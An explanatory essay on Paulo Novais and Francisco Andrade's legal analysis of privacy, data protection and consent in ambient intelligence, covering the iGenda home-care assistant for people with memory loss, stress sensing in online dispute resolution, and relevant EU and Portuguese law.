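# Paulo Novais and Francisco Andrade on privacy and consent in ambient intelligence

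## What is ambient intelligence, and why did Novais and Andrade study its law?

Ambient intelligence means surroundings fitted with sensors and software that recognise the people in them, infer what they need and respond, often unnoticed. Paulo Novais, a computer scientist, and Francisco Andrade, a lawyer, are both at the University of Minho in Portugal. With several colleagues, they have written about what the law allows such systems to record about people inside a home, and when those people's consent makes the recording lawful.

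People adjust an ordinary heating system with a dial. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Brey (2006) gives the example of one that, without being told, switches off when the house is empty, switches on when someone comes home, and chooses a temperature for each room from inferences about the people who use it. To do this, it has to detect who is at home and when, and a burglar could use a record of that.

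Brey explains how ambient intelligence differs from ordinary computing through an argument by David Tennenhouse of Intel Research. Since the 1960s, one person has usually sat at one computer, which waits for a command and carries it out. Tennenhouse thought this unworkable once a room holds hundreds of networked devices. A person who had to approve every exchange between them would be little more than a component, so the devices should anticipate what the person needs and act first. In the notes to a lecture, *The Role of Non-Intrusive Approaches in the Development of People-Aware Systems*, Novais (2016) describes the change as a move from people working with computers to computers working for people. But when people give a command, they know that a machine is at work and can decline to use it. A heating system that acts on inference doesn't give them that chance unless its designers build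 it in.

The idea came from Philips Research in 1999. By Brey's account, the European Union then made it the leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006, with 3.7 billion euros available. A 2001 European report imagined daily life in 2010, including a traveller called Maria whose wrist device takes her through airport security, arranges a rental car and adapts her hotel room to her tastes. In *New Applications of Ambient Intelligence*, Carneiro and Novais judged that these scenarios were still science fiction, although they thought the hardware was good enough. They asked whether people want a refrigerator to decide on the price and quality of their groceries, or want strangers to have their personal information. They also wrote that computer scientists, who do most of the building, often disregard the problem of privacy.

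Novais works on ambient intelligence, behaviour analysis and conflict resolution, and co-founded Minho's master's course in law and informatics. Andrade works in the university's School of Law. Their joint papers on home care, published from 2012 to 2018, all concern iGenda, an assistant for people with memory loss, and all have the computer scientist Ângelo Costa as first author. The first was a 2012 conference paper, *Privacy and Data Protection in Elderly Healthcare*, by Costa, Andrade and colleagues. Costa, Andrade and Novais followed it in 2013 with a longer chapter, *Privacy and Data Protection towards Elderly Healthcare*. *A Legal Framework for Elderly Healthcare Platform*, by Costa, Yelshyna and colleagues, appeared as a journal article in 2017, and the same six authors published a chapter, *Data Protection in Elderly Health Care Platforms*, in 2018. Aliaksandra Yelshyna, the second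 author of the last two, had written a thesis on ambient intelligence and data protection in 2014, supervised by Andrade and Novais. A separate line of work deals with software that estimates the stress of people in an online dispute.

Their motive is clearest in the 2013 chapter. Doctors follow a professional code that protects patients' privacy, but Costa and colleagues saw no equivalent for the technicians who read and process patients' data every day. They found this gap unacceptable, but they did not want to stop technicians from handling the data, because hospitals depend on its flow. The 2012 paper states more bluntly that following the privacy rules strictly may make clinical care worse. So the researchers were looking for a balance between privacy and care from the start, and they were also building one of the systems in question.

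### Two rights, not one

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Costa and colleagues separate these two rights, which lawyers often treat together. They follow a 2008 article by Paul De Hert, Serge Gutwirth and others, *Legal Safeguards for Privacy and Data Protection in Ambient Intelligence*. Privacy can forbid watching altogether in certain places or situations, such as a bathroom. Data protection starts from the assumption that somebody will collect the data and sets conditions on what they do with it. De Hert and his co-authors call privacy instruments opacity tools, because they keep others from looking in, and data protection instruments transparency tools, because they open the people who hold data to scrutiny.

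The distinction matters in practice because a system can protect personal data well and still invade privacy. A bathroom camera might encrypt its pictures, delete them within the hour and come with a clear notice on the door, but it would still film people in a place where they expect not to be watched.

Novais and Andrade's other main source is Rouvroy (2008), *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence*. Rouvroy builds on Philip Agre's formula that privacy is freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's own identity, and that control over personal information is control over part of the identity one projects to the world. This freedom and control both serve individual autonomy, so Rouvroy worries that surroundings that adapt to a profile of the user may shape the person as well as serve them.

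The 2013 chapter separates the two rights less sharply than De Hert's scheme would suggest. It places control over one's projected identity under privacy, and Agre's formula ties that control to personal information. It also divides intimacy into a negative side, which is keeping others from knowing what belongs to oneself, and a positive side, which is control over information about oneself and is very close to data protection. Most of the legal analysis that follows concerns conditions on the use of data, with little attention to what should be off limits. The 2012 paper, for instance, describes a fall detector that needs at least one camera in each room, without specifying whether that includes the bathroom.

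### From readings to knowledge

Novais and Andrade worried most about what a system can infer from many measurements together, more than about any single one. The 2013 chapter gives the example of a nurse at hospital triage, who collects data by writing down a patient's answers. The data become information when a person or program relates the answers to one another and gives them a meaning. Knowledge comes when context connects events that had seemed unrelated.

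Suppose a home logs when the refrigerator opens, when the bathroom light goes on and how long someone takes to cross the hall. None of these records looks medical, but over two months a program might find that the person eats fewer meals, uses the bathroom more at night and walks more slowly, and infer an illness they have told nobody about. Rouvroy similarly describes data mining as a statistical method that finds correlations between observable things to predict what cannot be observed, with a margin of error.

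This is legally difficult because European law sorts data by kind. It treats health data as sensitive and forbids processing them unless a listed exception applies. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the Court of Justice read "data concerning health" broadly, to cover every aspect of a person's physical and mental health. On that reading, the inferred illness would seem to be health data, even though no single entry in the log was health data. Costa and colleagues ask in 2013 whether sensitivity depends on context but do not settle the point.

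They call the wider danger "dataveillance", a term they take from a 1988 article by Roger Clarke. It means surveillance through people's data, and they describe it in the 2013 chapter as the "massive collection, aggregation and algorithmic analysis of data on everyone and everything". They also cite a warning from Rouvroy and Yves Poullet that people whose choices and emotions are constantly observed may become less able to live by their own choices. This warning is an argument from legal theory and is best read as a reason for caution, since neither the 2012 paper nor the 2013 chapter offers evidence of how people behave in a monitored home.

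### The law they worked under

For most of the series, the governing law was Directive 95/46/EC, the European data protection law of 1995. It required member states to pass their own laws, and Portugal did so with Law 67/98. The rules in these two laws recur in all the papers, and two of the rules constrain ambient intelligence most. Purpose limitation bars a controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) from using data in ways incompatible with the stated purpose for which it was collected. Data minimisation lets the controller process only the data that the purpose requires. A system that learns by gathering whatever might later prove useful is hard to reconcile with either rule.

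Law 67/98 also prohibited the processing of health data, with exceptions. One is the express consent of the data subject, the person whom the data are about. Another is a vital interest when that person cannot consent, as in a coma. A third covers prevention, diagnosis and treatment by professionals bound to secrecy, provided that the controller keeps the data secure and notifies the national data protection commission. In 2000 the commission accepted that telemedicine falls under this medical exception, which Novais and Andrade describe as an open window for systems like theirs. Consent was therefore never the only legal route, although most of their analysis is about it.

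The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 to replace the directive, and it has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. It kept most of the older principles. Its additions include a definition of profiling, as automated processing that evaluates or predicts a person's traits or behaviour, and a duty in Article 25 to build data protection into a system from the design stage. Article 9 repeats the ban on processing health data, again with exceptions for explicit consent and medical care.

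The 2017 paper appeared during the change from the directive to the GDPR. It usefully cites both alongside the Portuguese law, but some of its GDPR references appear to come from a draft. It places data protection by design in Article 23 at one point and in Article 25 at another; only Article 25 is right for the regulation as adopted. The substance is sound, but anyone using the paper as a guide should check the article numbers.

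The authors' account of the Portuguese Constitution has a larger problem. In 2012, 2013 and 2017 they write that Article 35 forbids using computers to process data about private life, then present consent as an exception, citing Law 67/98. That would be odd, since an ordinary statute cannot normally waive a constitutional ban.

Leiden University's *Portugal*, part of a database on party law, reproduces two versions of the third paragraph of Article 35 of the Portuguese constitution. In the 1982 version, the ban on storing information about private life, political convictions, religion and the like had one exception, for statistics that don't identify anyone. The 1997 version added two more: the data subject's express consent, and authorisation by law with guarantees of non-discrimination. Novais and Andrade's description therefore fits the 1982 text fairly well and the text in force when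 they wrote rather badly. Law 67/98, passed a year after the revision, could rely on exceptions already in the constitution. On balance the revision helps their case, because it gives a constitutional basis to consent to a monitoring system and, potentially, to a statute that allows medical processing without consent.

### What counts as consent

Both the directive and the GDPR require consent to be free, specific and informed. For sensitive data, it must also be explicit. Costa and colleagues discuss these four conditions one by one in their 2017 article. Each is easier to understand through an example of consent that doesn't meet it.

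- Free consent is a voluntary decision by someone in possession of all their faculties, without coercion, which they can withdraw at any time without penalty. A nursing home that gives beds only to people who accept a camera in the bedroom has not obtained it.

- Specific consent refers to a well-defined situation. The authors' own example of a failure is a general agreement to the collection of one's medical data and to its later transfer among past and future health professionals. If the purpose changes, the controller has to ask again.

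- Informed consent rests on an understanding of the facts and of what follows from agreeing: which data, for what purpose, who will receive them, what rights the person keeps. A tenant who agrees to a "smart meter", and does not learn that the landlord can read her sleeping hours from it, has not given informed consent.

- Explicit consent is fully and clearly expressed. Someone who straps on a wristband that a clinic has handed over may well be willing to have it record their pulse, but willingness that others must read from conduct is not enough for health data.

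The first of these definitions is hard to meet. Users of an assistant designed for people with memory loss may not have "all their faculties", and coercion is hard to rule out when one side in a dispute fears that refusing a stress monitor would look evasive.

Brey doubts that consent in ambient intelligence will often be free or informed. Refusing may mean going without the service, and he cites the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who likened consent to blackmail when people have only one real option. People also trade their data for discounts with little idea of what a company will do with the data. Because the devices are everywhere, out of sight and quick to act, nobody can approve each recording as it happens, so users will mostly have to trust the settings the manufacturer chose.

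FIDIS, a European research network on identity in the information society, found data minimisation, purpose specification and informed explicit consent "entirely at odds" with ambient intelligence. It argued that the technology could not develop at all if regulators applied the existing legal framework, and called for a revision that would still protect autonomy and the other values behind the rules.

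The Minho authors did not go that far. In 2012 Costa and colleagues warned against banning such services by applying legal principles too rigidly, and pointed out that health care is also a fundamental right. But they kept the principles and looked for part of the answer in privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what a system collects or discloses, and transparency-enhancing technologies, which help people see and control what it holds about them. Whether a working system can satisfy the rules this way is a separate question. The approach also relies heavily on consent, since the 2012 paper requires the user's permanent cooperation and allows an exception only for someone who cannot consent and whose vital interests are at stake.

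## Can an elderly person consent to a home assistant that monitors and profiles them?

iGenda's designers had a particular user in mind. In 2013 Costa and colleagues divided memory loss into three stages and aimed the assistant at the second, mild cognitive impairment, in which people have frequent gaps in memory but can still make their own decisions. Such a person can consent in principle. In practice she has to agree to a great deal at once, often with a relative at her elbow, and her memory may get worse after she has agreed. By 2017 the authors were also describing iGenda's users more broadly, as "elderly or mentally impaired people", which takes in some who cannot consent at all.

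### The parts of iGenda

iGenda is built around a calendar that other people can write in, and three programs run it. One of them, the Agenda Manager, receives each message, checks that the sender is on the user's list of authorised people, passes the request to the right program and logs the connection.

The Conflicts Manager then looks for a free slot, ranking each request by who sent it. An appointment from the user's doctor has priority 1, or 2 if the doctor marks it as minor, while a friend's event can rank no higher than 4. When events clash, the program can shorten or move them, including those already in the calendar. So a check-up the doctor requests for Thursday noon may displace a lunch the user arranged with a friend last week. Costa and colleagues do not explain how the program ranks the user's own plans.

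The Free Time Manager fills the remaining gaps with activities the user enjoys. It picks favourites more often but adds a random element to avoid monotony. If an activity needs company, the program contacts the other person's iGenda. The user can ignore these suggestions, and the program learns from what she does.

Several monitoring services send data to this core. Body sensors record the heart's electrical activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and the user's phone tracks her position by GPS. The software uses the readings to prepare a health report for her doctor. If it detects a sustained decline, it can add an appointment to both their calendars without either of them asking.

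In a 2012 paper, Costa and colleagues add cameras that detect falls, because body-worn sensors raise too many false alarms. Ordinary and thermal cameras, at least one in each room, pick out the outline of a human body, and a program checks whether the outline matches a fallen position.

The last service is the profile. It starts with the user's answers to questions and grows as the software silently records her choices. It holds things even her relatives do not know. Technicians under a duty of secrecy check the entries, weight them and link them together, because the automatic links are sometimes wrong. In 2017 Costa and colleagues wanted the profile to mirror the user's personality closely enough for iGenda to make minor decisions in her place and adjust devices in the home. They decided against anonymous data because a program that learns from it fits the average person, and someone with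 several illnesses is far from average.

### Who learns of a fall

Suppose a widow of 82 who uses iGenda falls in her hallway at night. The camera program recognises the position, and iGenda asks her whether she is hurt. If she wants help or does not answer, it alerts the emergency services. Her readings also go to the main server, which updates her clinical chart and may book a visit to her doctor. Taken together, the three papers allow all of the following people to receive data from that night:

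- The emergency operators get her location and her vital signs, and can talk to her through speakers and microphones in the house.

- Her doctor and other professional carers, including any private care company she pays, can open her full health record.

- Relatives and friends whom she has authorised can see the new appointment in her calendar, and some may have access to everything.

- iGenda's technicians can review and correct the data.

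- Other hospitals and medical centres may receive her records through linked projects such as VirtualECare, an earlier care platform from the same group.

- The mobile phone company carries the messages, and the authors count it as a third party with access to them.

The authors narrowed some of these roles over time. In 2012 and 2013, family members could have full access, and technicians worked through the collected data. By 2017, relatives saw mostly what the user had chosen to share, and technicians mostly maintained the structure of the database, although they could still edit and delete its contents.

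iGenda encrypts its databases with AES-128, a standard cipher. Costa and colleagues acknowledge in 2017 that this mainly keeps out strangers, while most of iGenda's risks come from inside. Technicians, carers and medical staff can get past the encryption because they have authorised access. A nephew who reads in the calendar that his aunt is seeing a neurologist, and tells the rest of the family, has not broken any code. The Agenda Manager's log might show that he connected, but only afterwards, and it cannot show what he did with the news.

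### What she would have to agree to

Under Novais and Andrade's conditions, one signature could not cover all of this. "Helping you live at home" would be too vague a purpose. The widow's consent to fall detection would not cover a profile of how she likes to spend her afternoons. If a hospital later wanted the camera images to study how elderly people walk, that would be a new purpose, and the hospital or iGenda would need her consent again.

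Informed consent also requires the elderly person to know, among other things, that the sensors and cameras are there and who is responsible for the data. Costa and colleagues wrote in 2017 that iGenda gives users this information in a readable privacy policy and collects their consent through a digital form. A user who asks to see her data also learns the logic behind any automated decision.

These duties fit poorly with a technology that its designers want people to stop noticing. Engineers call such a system "transparent", meaning that users don't notice it, whereas data protection lawyers use the word for a system whose workings people can see. The 2017 paper uses both meanings, and they conflict when it discusses a proposal by Portet and colleagues that assisted homes should announce changes by voice and visual cues. The paper objects that this would spoil the system's smooth integration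 into people's lives. That objection seems weak for this group of users, because someone with memory loss may well forget that she agreed to a camera, and an occasional spoken reminder would give her a chance to change her mind.

If the widow is unconscious after the fall, the exception for vital interests allows the emergency call without her consent. But it could not justify months of filming before the fall, when she was awake and someone could have asked her. The exception for medical care covers more, but only for professionals bound to secrecy. Her friends have no such duty, and it is hard to describe a record of her favourite pastimes as treatment. Consent therefore matters most for the social and leisure parts of iGenda, even though they look the most harmless.

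Costa and colleagues also discuss a right not to know, which they call a right of "unknowingness". Their example is a terminal diagnosis, which they say the user should hear from a person, not the platform. That is sensible, but they describe other people withholding information in the user's interest, not the user choosing not to hear it. Withholding it also conflicts with her right to see her own data. And if iGenda adds a visit to a cancer specialist to her calendar as soon as the results arrive, she and her relatives may guess the diagnosis before a doctor has spoken to her.

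### Whose answer is it?

The 2017 paper acknowledges that users typically don't understand what the platform does and have to trust it completely. Trust is a poor substitute for the understanding that informed consent requires. The paper also accepts that elderly people may depend on others too much to give valid consent.

Costa and colleagues' most practical worry is that other people may see or answer messages meant for the user. A user with poor eyesight, for example, may ask her son to read a message on the screen to her. He then learns what it contains, and if it is a request for consent, he may accept it without her knowing. The system would still record this as her agreement. Passwords get in the way of normal use and are impossible for some people with dementia, and fingerprint readers help only if people use them. Costa and colleagues found no solution that was both secure and acceptable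 to users, so they resorted to teaching people to use the platform correctly.

Consent can be a problem as early as the application, because someone other than the user can apply for iGenda. The authors warn that this could give an outside care company full control.

They did draft an informed consent form that followed Portuguese law. Although their paper calls consent a cornerstone of data protection, they wrote that they did not think the form was the best approach, but that it was the only measure they could implement at the time. For ethical problems that still needed work, they pointed to other literature, including a review by Novitzky and colleagues of the ethics of ambient assisted living for people with dementia.

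### Help that is hard to refuse

iGenda is supposed to let people live independently for longer. Costa and colleagues concede that it may have the opposite effect, because people who rely on the platform tend to lead more dependent lives. A person who has left her appointments to iGenda for two years may find it hard to manage them again, and then her continued agreement says little about whether she still wants to be monitored.

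They also expect some users to feel that they have lost control. In 2013 they warned that a system that decides without asking can change someone's life substantially before that person notices. In 2017 they added that cameras may make people behave unnaturally, which would distort the data, and that outside care companies could override the leisure activities in a user's calendar. Some users may come to resent a platform they feel obliged to use because they need its help.

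The user has a right to object to the processing of her data, but she may lose "some or all" of iGenda's features if she objects. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' first condition, that people must be able to withdraw consent without any penalty. Whether the loss amounts to a penalty depends largely on which features she loses. Nobody can offer fall detection to a person who refuses every fall sensor, so losing it is a consequence of her choice. Losing the fall alarm because she refused the leisure profile would be much closer to a penalty. In the 2012 paper, the body sensors, cameras and profiling are services independent of iGenda's core structure, so it should be possible to switch off one and keep the others. The authors mention privacy-friendly default settings that let people refuse access to optional information, but they do not say which services would remain available after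 each refusal.

### The proposed remedies

The 2017 paper ends by recommending courses that explain the technology and how it will affect the user's life. It also recommends that users have a say in new features, and that carers and technicians learn exactly what their roles are, sign confidentiality contracts and accept regular reviews of their activity by an independent group.

None of the three papers from 2012, 2013 and 2017 reports a test of these remedies on users, so their value is a matter of judgement. Training looks least promising for the people who most need protection, since it helps only as long as they remember it, and staff would have to repeat it. Contracts and outside reviews don't depend on the user's memory, and they deal directly with the insiders whom the authors consider the main risk. Reviewers could use the Agenda Manager's log. But a review takes place after the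 event, and Costa and colleagues say that technical monitoring, too, can detect an abuse of trust only once it has happened.

### Visitors, cameras and failing memory

Later researchers have looked more closely at the other people in the house. GoodBrother, a European research network that ran from 2020 to 2024, studied cameras and microphones in assisted living. One task in its *State of the art on ethical, legal, and social issues* (2022) was to find out how to manage the privacy preferences of people who share a space.

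*Position paper on ethical, legal and social challenges*, by network members Ake-Kob, Aleksic and colleagues, describes Anna, an invented widow of 77 in a Polish city who tends to fall in the bathroom at night. Her son has decided to install a video system that sends an image to him and to her healthcare provider when she falls. Anna is afraid that someone will see her naked and that her friends will stop visiting, and she does not know whether she needs their consent to film them. iGenda's cameras would record visitors too, but when the Minho authors discuss consent, they deal with the user and hardly mention guests.

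Ake-Kob and colleagues conclude that a single yes-or-no consent does not suit assisted living. They recommend controls that people can adjust over time, perhaps with gestures, and software that hides bystanders who have not consented. They also mention leaving the bathroom camera off, but Anna usually falls in the bathroom, so the type of sensor matters as much as its settings. Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues have built a home video system that can blur or pixelate a person, replace them with an avatar or remove them from the picture. Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, describe laser and radar devices that detect movement without taking an identifiable image, and camera systems that analyse video inside the home without sending it out. If the Minho group had been able to use such sensors, putting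 a device in every room would have intruded much less on privacy, though the sensors would still have recorded where people were and when.

Kadem and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of sensors in dementia care from 2015 to 2025. They rate wearable sensors as best for early dementia and sensors in the surroundings as best for advanced dementia, because people with advanced dementia often forget, remove or resist a device on their body. This is sound engineering, but it means the sensors best suited to advanced dementia are also the ones a person is least able to refuse. Someone who can no longer follow a consent form can still refuse a wristband by taking it off, but they can't remove a radar unit from the ceiling.

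Researchers now mostly treat consent as something to renew. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a 2025 review, recommends checking regularly that participants still understand the study and want to take part. It quotes a study warning that people who forget why they are being observed may become anxious and disable or destroy the equipment. *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, a 2025 study of alerts for missing people with dementia, says that a diagnosis does not by itself mean incapacity, and that assessors should see people when they are least confused. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) says changing staff and visiting relatives make continuing agreement even harder, and recommends cautious default settings and simple ways to pause a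 device.

Family members may also disagree with the person they care for. In *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the 2025 protocol for a pilot study in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, the wishes of the person with dementia took precedence over the family's. The researchers also monitored consent throughout, and participants could leave at any time without consequences. The study had ethics committees and staff to apply these rules, but a family that buys a monitoring system for a parent has neither. *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes that most products assume one carer and one older person, with few options for consent that changes. The forum argues that consent should not be the sole pillar of data privacy for such devices. This is also a fair criticism of the Minho papers, which put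 a lot of weight on the user's "permanent cooperation".

Portuguese law on people who can no longer decide alone changed a year after the 2017 paper. Carvalho explains that a court could previously place someone under interdiction if they could not manage themselves and their property, or under a lesser regime if they could not manage their property. Law 49/2018 replaced both with the status of "supported adult", under which a court orders help for the person. According to *Maior acompanhado o estudo sobre a reforma legislativa*, the court must fit the support to each person's needs, and the law limits the supporter's powers.

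A son therefore seems to have no authority to accept a request on his mother's screen merely because he is her son. ePortugal's *Scheme of the adult accompanied*, a government guide, lists the people who can ask a court for support: the person concerned, a spouse or unmarried partner, a relative entitled to inherit, or the public prosecutor. It also explains that any adult may choose a supporter in advance, and that others must respect this choice. That option suits iGenda's original users particularly well, because people with mild impairment can still choose for themselves. They could name the supporter when they sign up, and tell that person which kinds of monitoring they would refuse.

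## Can people in a dispute consent to having their stress measured?

Online dispute resolution is negotiation or mediation over the internet, with software that helps the parties or the mediator. Most people who use it can decide for themselves, unlike some of iGenda's users. But they face an opponent, and either having their stress measured or refusing may change what they win or lose.

A mediator who meets two people in person can see one of them stiffen at an offer and suggest a break, but online she may have only their typed messages. In *Context-aware Environments for Online Dispute Resolution*, Carneiro, Novais, Andrade and colleagues (2012) proposed restoring some of this information with sensors in the parties' tablets and phones. The mediator could call a pause when someone became too stressed, or warn a party that their lack of cooperation was putting the process at risk. In a later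 phase, the parties would also see each other's state, perhaps through animated avatars.

### How the software reads a touch

While someone uses the platform, the software records four things:

- The touch pattern is the way pressure rises and falls while the finger is on the screen.

- Accuracy is the share of touches that land on buttons and text fields, where there is something to press, and not on empty parts of the screen.

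- Intensity is the pressure of the touch, and the software looks mainly at its peak.

- Acceleration shows how abruptly the device moves, after a filter has removed the jolts that the touches themselves cause.

A calm touch typically starts at or near its greatest pressure and then fades, while a stressed one lasts longer and climbs to a higher peak before falling. To compare touches, the software fits a curve to each, f(x) = ax² + bx + c, where x is time and f(x) is pressure. It chooses a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured pressures. A decision tree, a chain of simple tests learned from examples, then labels the touch as stressed or calm.

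Carneiro and colleagues trained their decision tree on 349 touches, and it labelled 271 of 349 correctly, or about 78%. They do not say whether they tested it on any touches outside the training data. If they did not, the figure is probably too high. They also do not explain how they knew which touches were made under stress. They admit that stress has no clear criterion, which makes systems like theirs hard to validate, and they planned to check the results against recordings of brain activity. The figure shows that the tree can separate two sets of touches fairly well, but not that it can distinguish a person upset by an offer from one who is typing on a train.

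The authors agree that one touch is not enough, and they base the estimate on many. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over eleven touches would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But the errors probably cluster in particular people. Someone who always presses hard may look stressed all afternoon, and more touches will not correct that. A training phase for each user should help, and the authors report that it gives better results.

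A related paper, Carneiro, Castillo and colleagues' *Stress Monitoring in Conflict Resolution Situations*, added a camera that measures movement by counting the pixels that change from one frame to the next. People who touched the screen harder also tended to move more. The correlation was strongest just after a new proposal arrived, at 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers took this as a sign of stress. But they also observed that people show both frustration and contentment more openly at that moment, and the correlation could reflect either.

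### From offers to a conflict style

The platform also estimates how each party handles conflict, using five styles that the behavioural scientists Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann described in the 1970s: competing, accommodating, avoiding, collaborating and compromising. It estimates a person's style from the offers they make. Psychologists usually use a questionnaire, but people can lie in one, and their style may change once the negotiation starts.

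Novais, Carneiro and colleagues tested this with a game in *Behavioural and Context Analysis in an Online Dispute Resolution Environment*. A manufacturer had to sell 6,000 light bulbs at 1.00 euro or more each, and a retailer had to buy them at 1.20 or less. If they failed, they went bankrupt. They could therefore agree on any price from 1.00 to 1.20. Under the 2012 formulas, an offer of 1.12 is compromising because it falls in the middle half of that range, between 1.05 and 1.15, while an offer of 1.18 is collaborating. A manufacturer who demanded 1.40 would be competing, and one who ignored an offer would be avoiding.

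"Collaborating" is a generous label for a manufacturer who asks for 1.18. Carneiro and colleagues concede that such an offer may be meant to exploit the other side's weakness, and they add a secondary "trend" style to refine the label. The players also did not know how wide the zone was, so a retailer who opened at 0.80 might have been greedy or might only have been trying to learn the price of bulbs.

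Fourteen people played, first in calm conditions and then with loud noises and devices that vibrated or misbehaved. Under stress their offers were on average 0.154 euros from the best outcome, compared with 0.071 when calm. Their conflict styles were slightly more competitive under stress, and the paper's conclusions list this among the results, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The calm phase was limited to ten rounds and the stressful phase to five minutes, so the time limit may explain some of the haste that the researchers attributed to stress.

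### Secret sensors or a signed form?

According to the 2012 paper, the user ideally "won't even know that he is being monitored", because knowing may be enough to change his behaviour. Novais and colleagues gave another reason in the light-bulb study: people will find it harder to cheat if they do not know how the platform compiles its information.

Two years later Andrade and Novais took nearly the opposite position. Santos, Andrade and Novais (2014), in *Sinergia na Resolução de Litígos em Linha*, treat the sensor data as sensitive and set these conditions:

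- All parties read and sign a consent form before the mediation starts, and the form tells them about the sensing technology.

- The devices collect data only while a party is using the platform for that mediation.

- Each party can veto the monitoring or withdraw an earlier consent at any time.

- The platform destroys what it has learned once the dispute is over.

This rules out the 2012 ideal, since nobody can give informed consent to sensors they do not know about. It probably also makes the measurements less accurate. A person who has read that the tablet measures pressure may press more gently, or the tablet may make them tense. Carneiro, Novais and colleagues, in *New Methods for Stress Assessment and Monitoring at the Workplace*, cite a survey in which 81% of monitored workers said that electronic observation made their jobs more stressful. The survey covered workers, but people in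 mediation would probably mind being monitored at least as much, because an opponent is present.

The camera paper contains a partial remedy. Its platform records how each person uses the login and account pages as a baseline, then looks for changes during the negotiation. If people sign the consent form before they first log in, both sets of readings will include any unease the monitoring causes, so comparing them may still be meaningful. They have to sign before logging in anyway, because the touch data collected at login is also personal data.

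For the storage of data, Santos and colleagues relied partly on Regulation 524/2013, the EU's regulation on online dispute resolution for consumers. It allowed only the bodies handling a dispute to access the data, and it required automatic deletion within six months of the dispute's end. The EU has since repealed it through Regulation 2024/3228, with effect from 20 July 2025, and has closed the complaints platform that it set up. The repeal does limited harm to the 2014 proposal, because those rules concerned the database of the EU's own platform and the form's promise to destroy the data at the end of the dispute was stricter. A harder problem is that the mediator can still remember which offer upset someone after the data is deleted.

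### Autonomy and "justified discrimination"

Rouvroy worries that a profile may shape the person. Santos and colleagues add the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people change because someone has classified them, so that the classification no longer fits. They reply that the sensors only observe cues that help the mediator. They conclude that the sensors leave the parties' autonomy intact, because the parties enter mediation by choice, control its terms and can reject any settlement.

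That is a good argument about the final decision to accept or reject a settlement, but it is weaker about everything that comes before. The same authors explain that when the platform detects a significant change in someone's stress or emotional state, it changes the list of outcomes it proposes. In the camera paper, the platform might propose an outcome closer to what the more stressed party wants, to calm them down. In 2012, Carneiro and colleagues wrote that detecting a party's conflict style, and "even inducing changes" in it, could be "a very powerful weapon for the mediator". People can freely accept a settlement without ever learning that the platform held back a better one because the other side seemed tense.

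The authors also concede that profiling discriminates, in the sense that it sorts people into categories, sometimes wrongly. They think this is justified because it doesn't exclude anyone from credit, insurance or other resources. But sorting people wrongly can do harm even when no one is excluded. For example, a customer and a shop might disagree about a refund of 600 euros. The shop's owner has a tremor, presses hard and often misses the buttons. The software takes this for stress, and the platform lowers its proposed refund from 400 euros to 300 to calm the owner. Neither party knows that the proposal is 100 euros lower because of a misreading.

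Santos and colleagues note that stress and fatigue may have causes unrelated to the dispute, and that standard categories could then lead to rash conclusions. They expect the mediator to clear up such errors by talking to the parties, together or in private. That could work well if the mediator showed people their own readings and asked about them, but it would not fix a proposal that the platform had already adjusted by itself.

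### What a refusal gives away

The veto does more than any other 2014 condition to make consent free, but the form weakens it. Mediation cannot start until everyone has signed the form, which both tells people about the sensors and sets out the principles of the mediation. Someone who signs to get a mediator may well assume that the sensors are compulsory. Separate signatures for the mediation and the sensors would avoid this.

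A party may fear that refusing will look evasive. The platform could ask each side in private, keep their answers secret, and switch the sensors on only if both agree, but a person who agreed and finds the sensors off would know that the other refused. To hide the reason, the platform could also leave the sensors off in some mediations at random. Or it could show each person's readings only to that person. A refusal would then mean much less, but the mediator would lose most of the intended benefit.

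Withdrawing consent during a session reveals even more. If someone turns the sensors off just after an offer of 450 euros, the other side learns that the offer mattered. This is also when people have most reason to withdraw, since the signals in the camera study were most closely linked right after a proposal. A rule would reduce the problem if it let either party withdraw at any time and then stopped the sensors for both, without notifying the other. Some of the problem would remain if the parties could see each other's avatars.

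Santos's *Increasing media richness in Online Dispute Resolution*, an English paper that anticipates much of the 2014 argument, suggests that the mediator, as a trusted third party, could manage data protection for users who do not want to do it themselves. But the mediator also wants the readings, so she is badly placed to advise anyone on whether to give them.

### Fatigue at work

The Minho group has used similar methods on people at computers. *Analysis of Mental Fatigue and Mood States in Workplaces*, by Pimenta, Carneiro, Novais and colleagues, estimates mental fatigue from the way people type and move a mouse. The group's program starts when the computer does and runs in the background, and the researchers say it keeps confidential which keys people press.

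They tested the program on fourteen students. Seven worked for three hours from nine on a Monday morning, and the other seven worked for three hours on a Thursday afternoon. Each hour the students rated their own fatigue. The program's average estimate was 1.6 for the Monday group, which rated itself at 1.4, and 3.3 for the Thursday group, which rated itself at 3.2. These group averages are close, but a manager who tells one employee to take a break is relying on an individual estimate. The students were also volunteers who did not risk losing a job.

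Pimenta and colleagues think workers will accept having their tiredness monitored more easily than software that counts their output, which makes them feel spied on. That depends on who sees the results. In their design, an organisation can give logins to both workers and managers, or to managers alone. If only managers have logins, an employee would produce a record of her own tiredness all day without being able to see it. Employees would also find it hard to refuse monitoring, since their employer decides their pay and promotion.

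### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this kind of pressure in Article 5, which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The ban has no exception for consent, so an employee's consent cannot make a banned system lawful.

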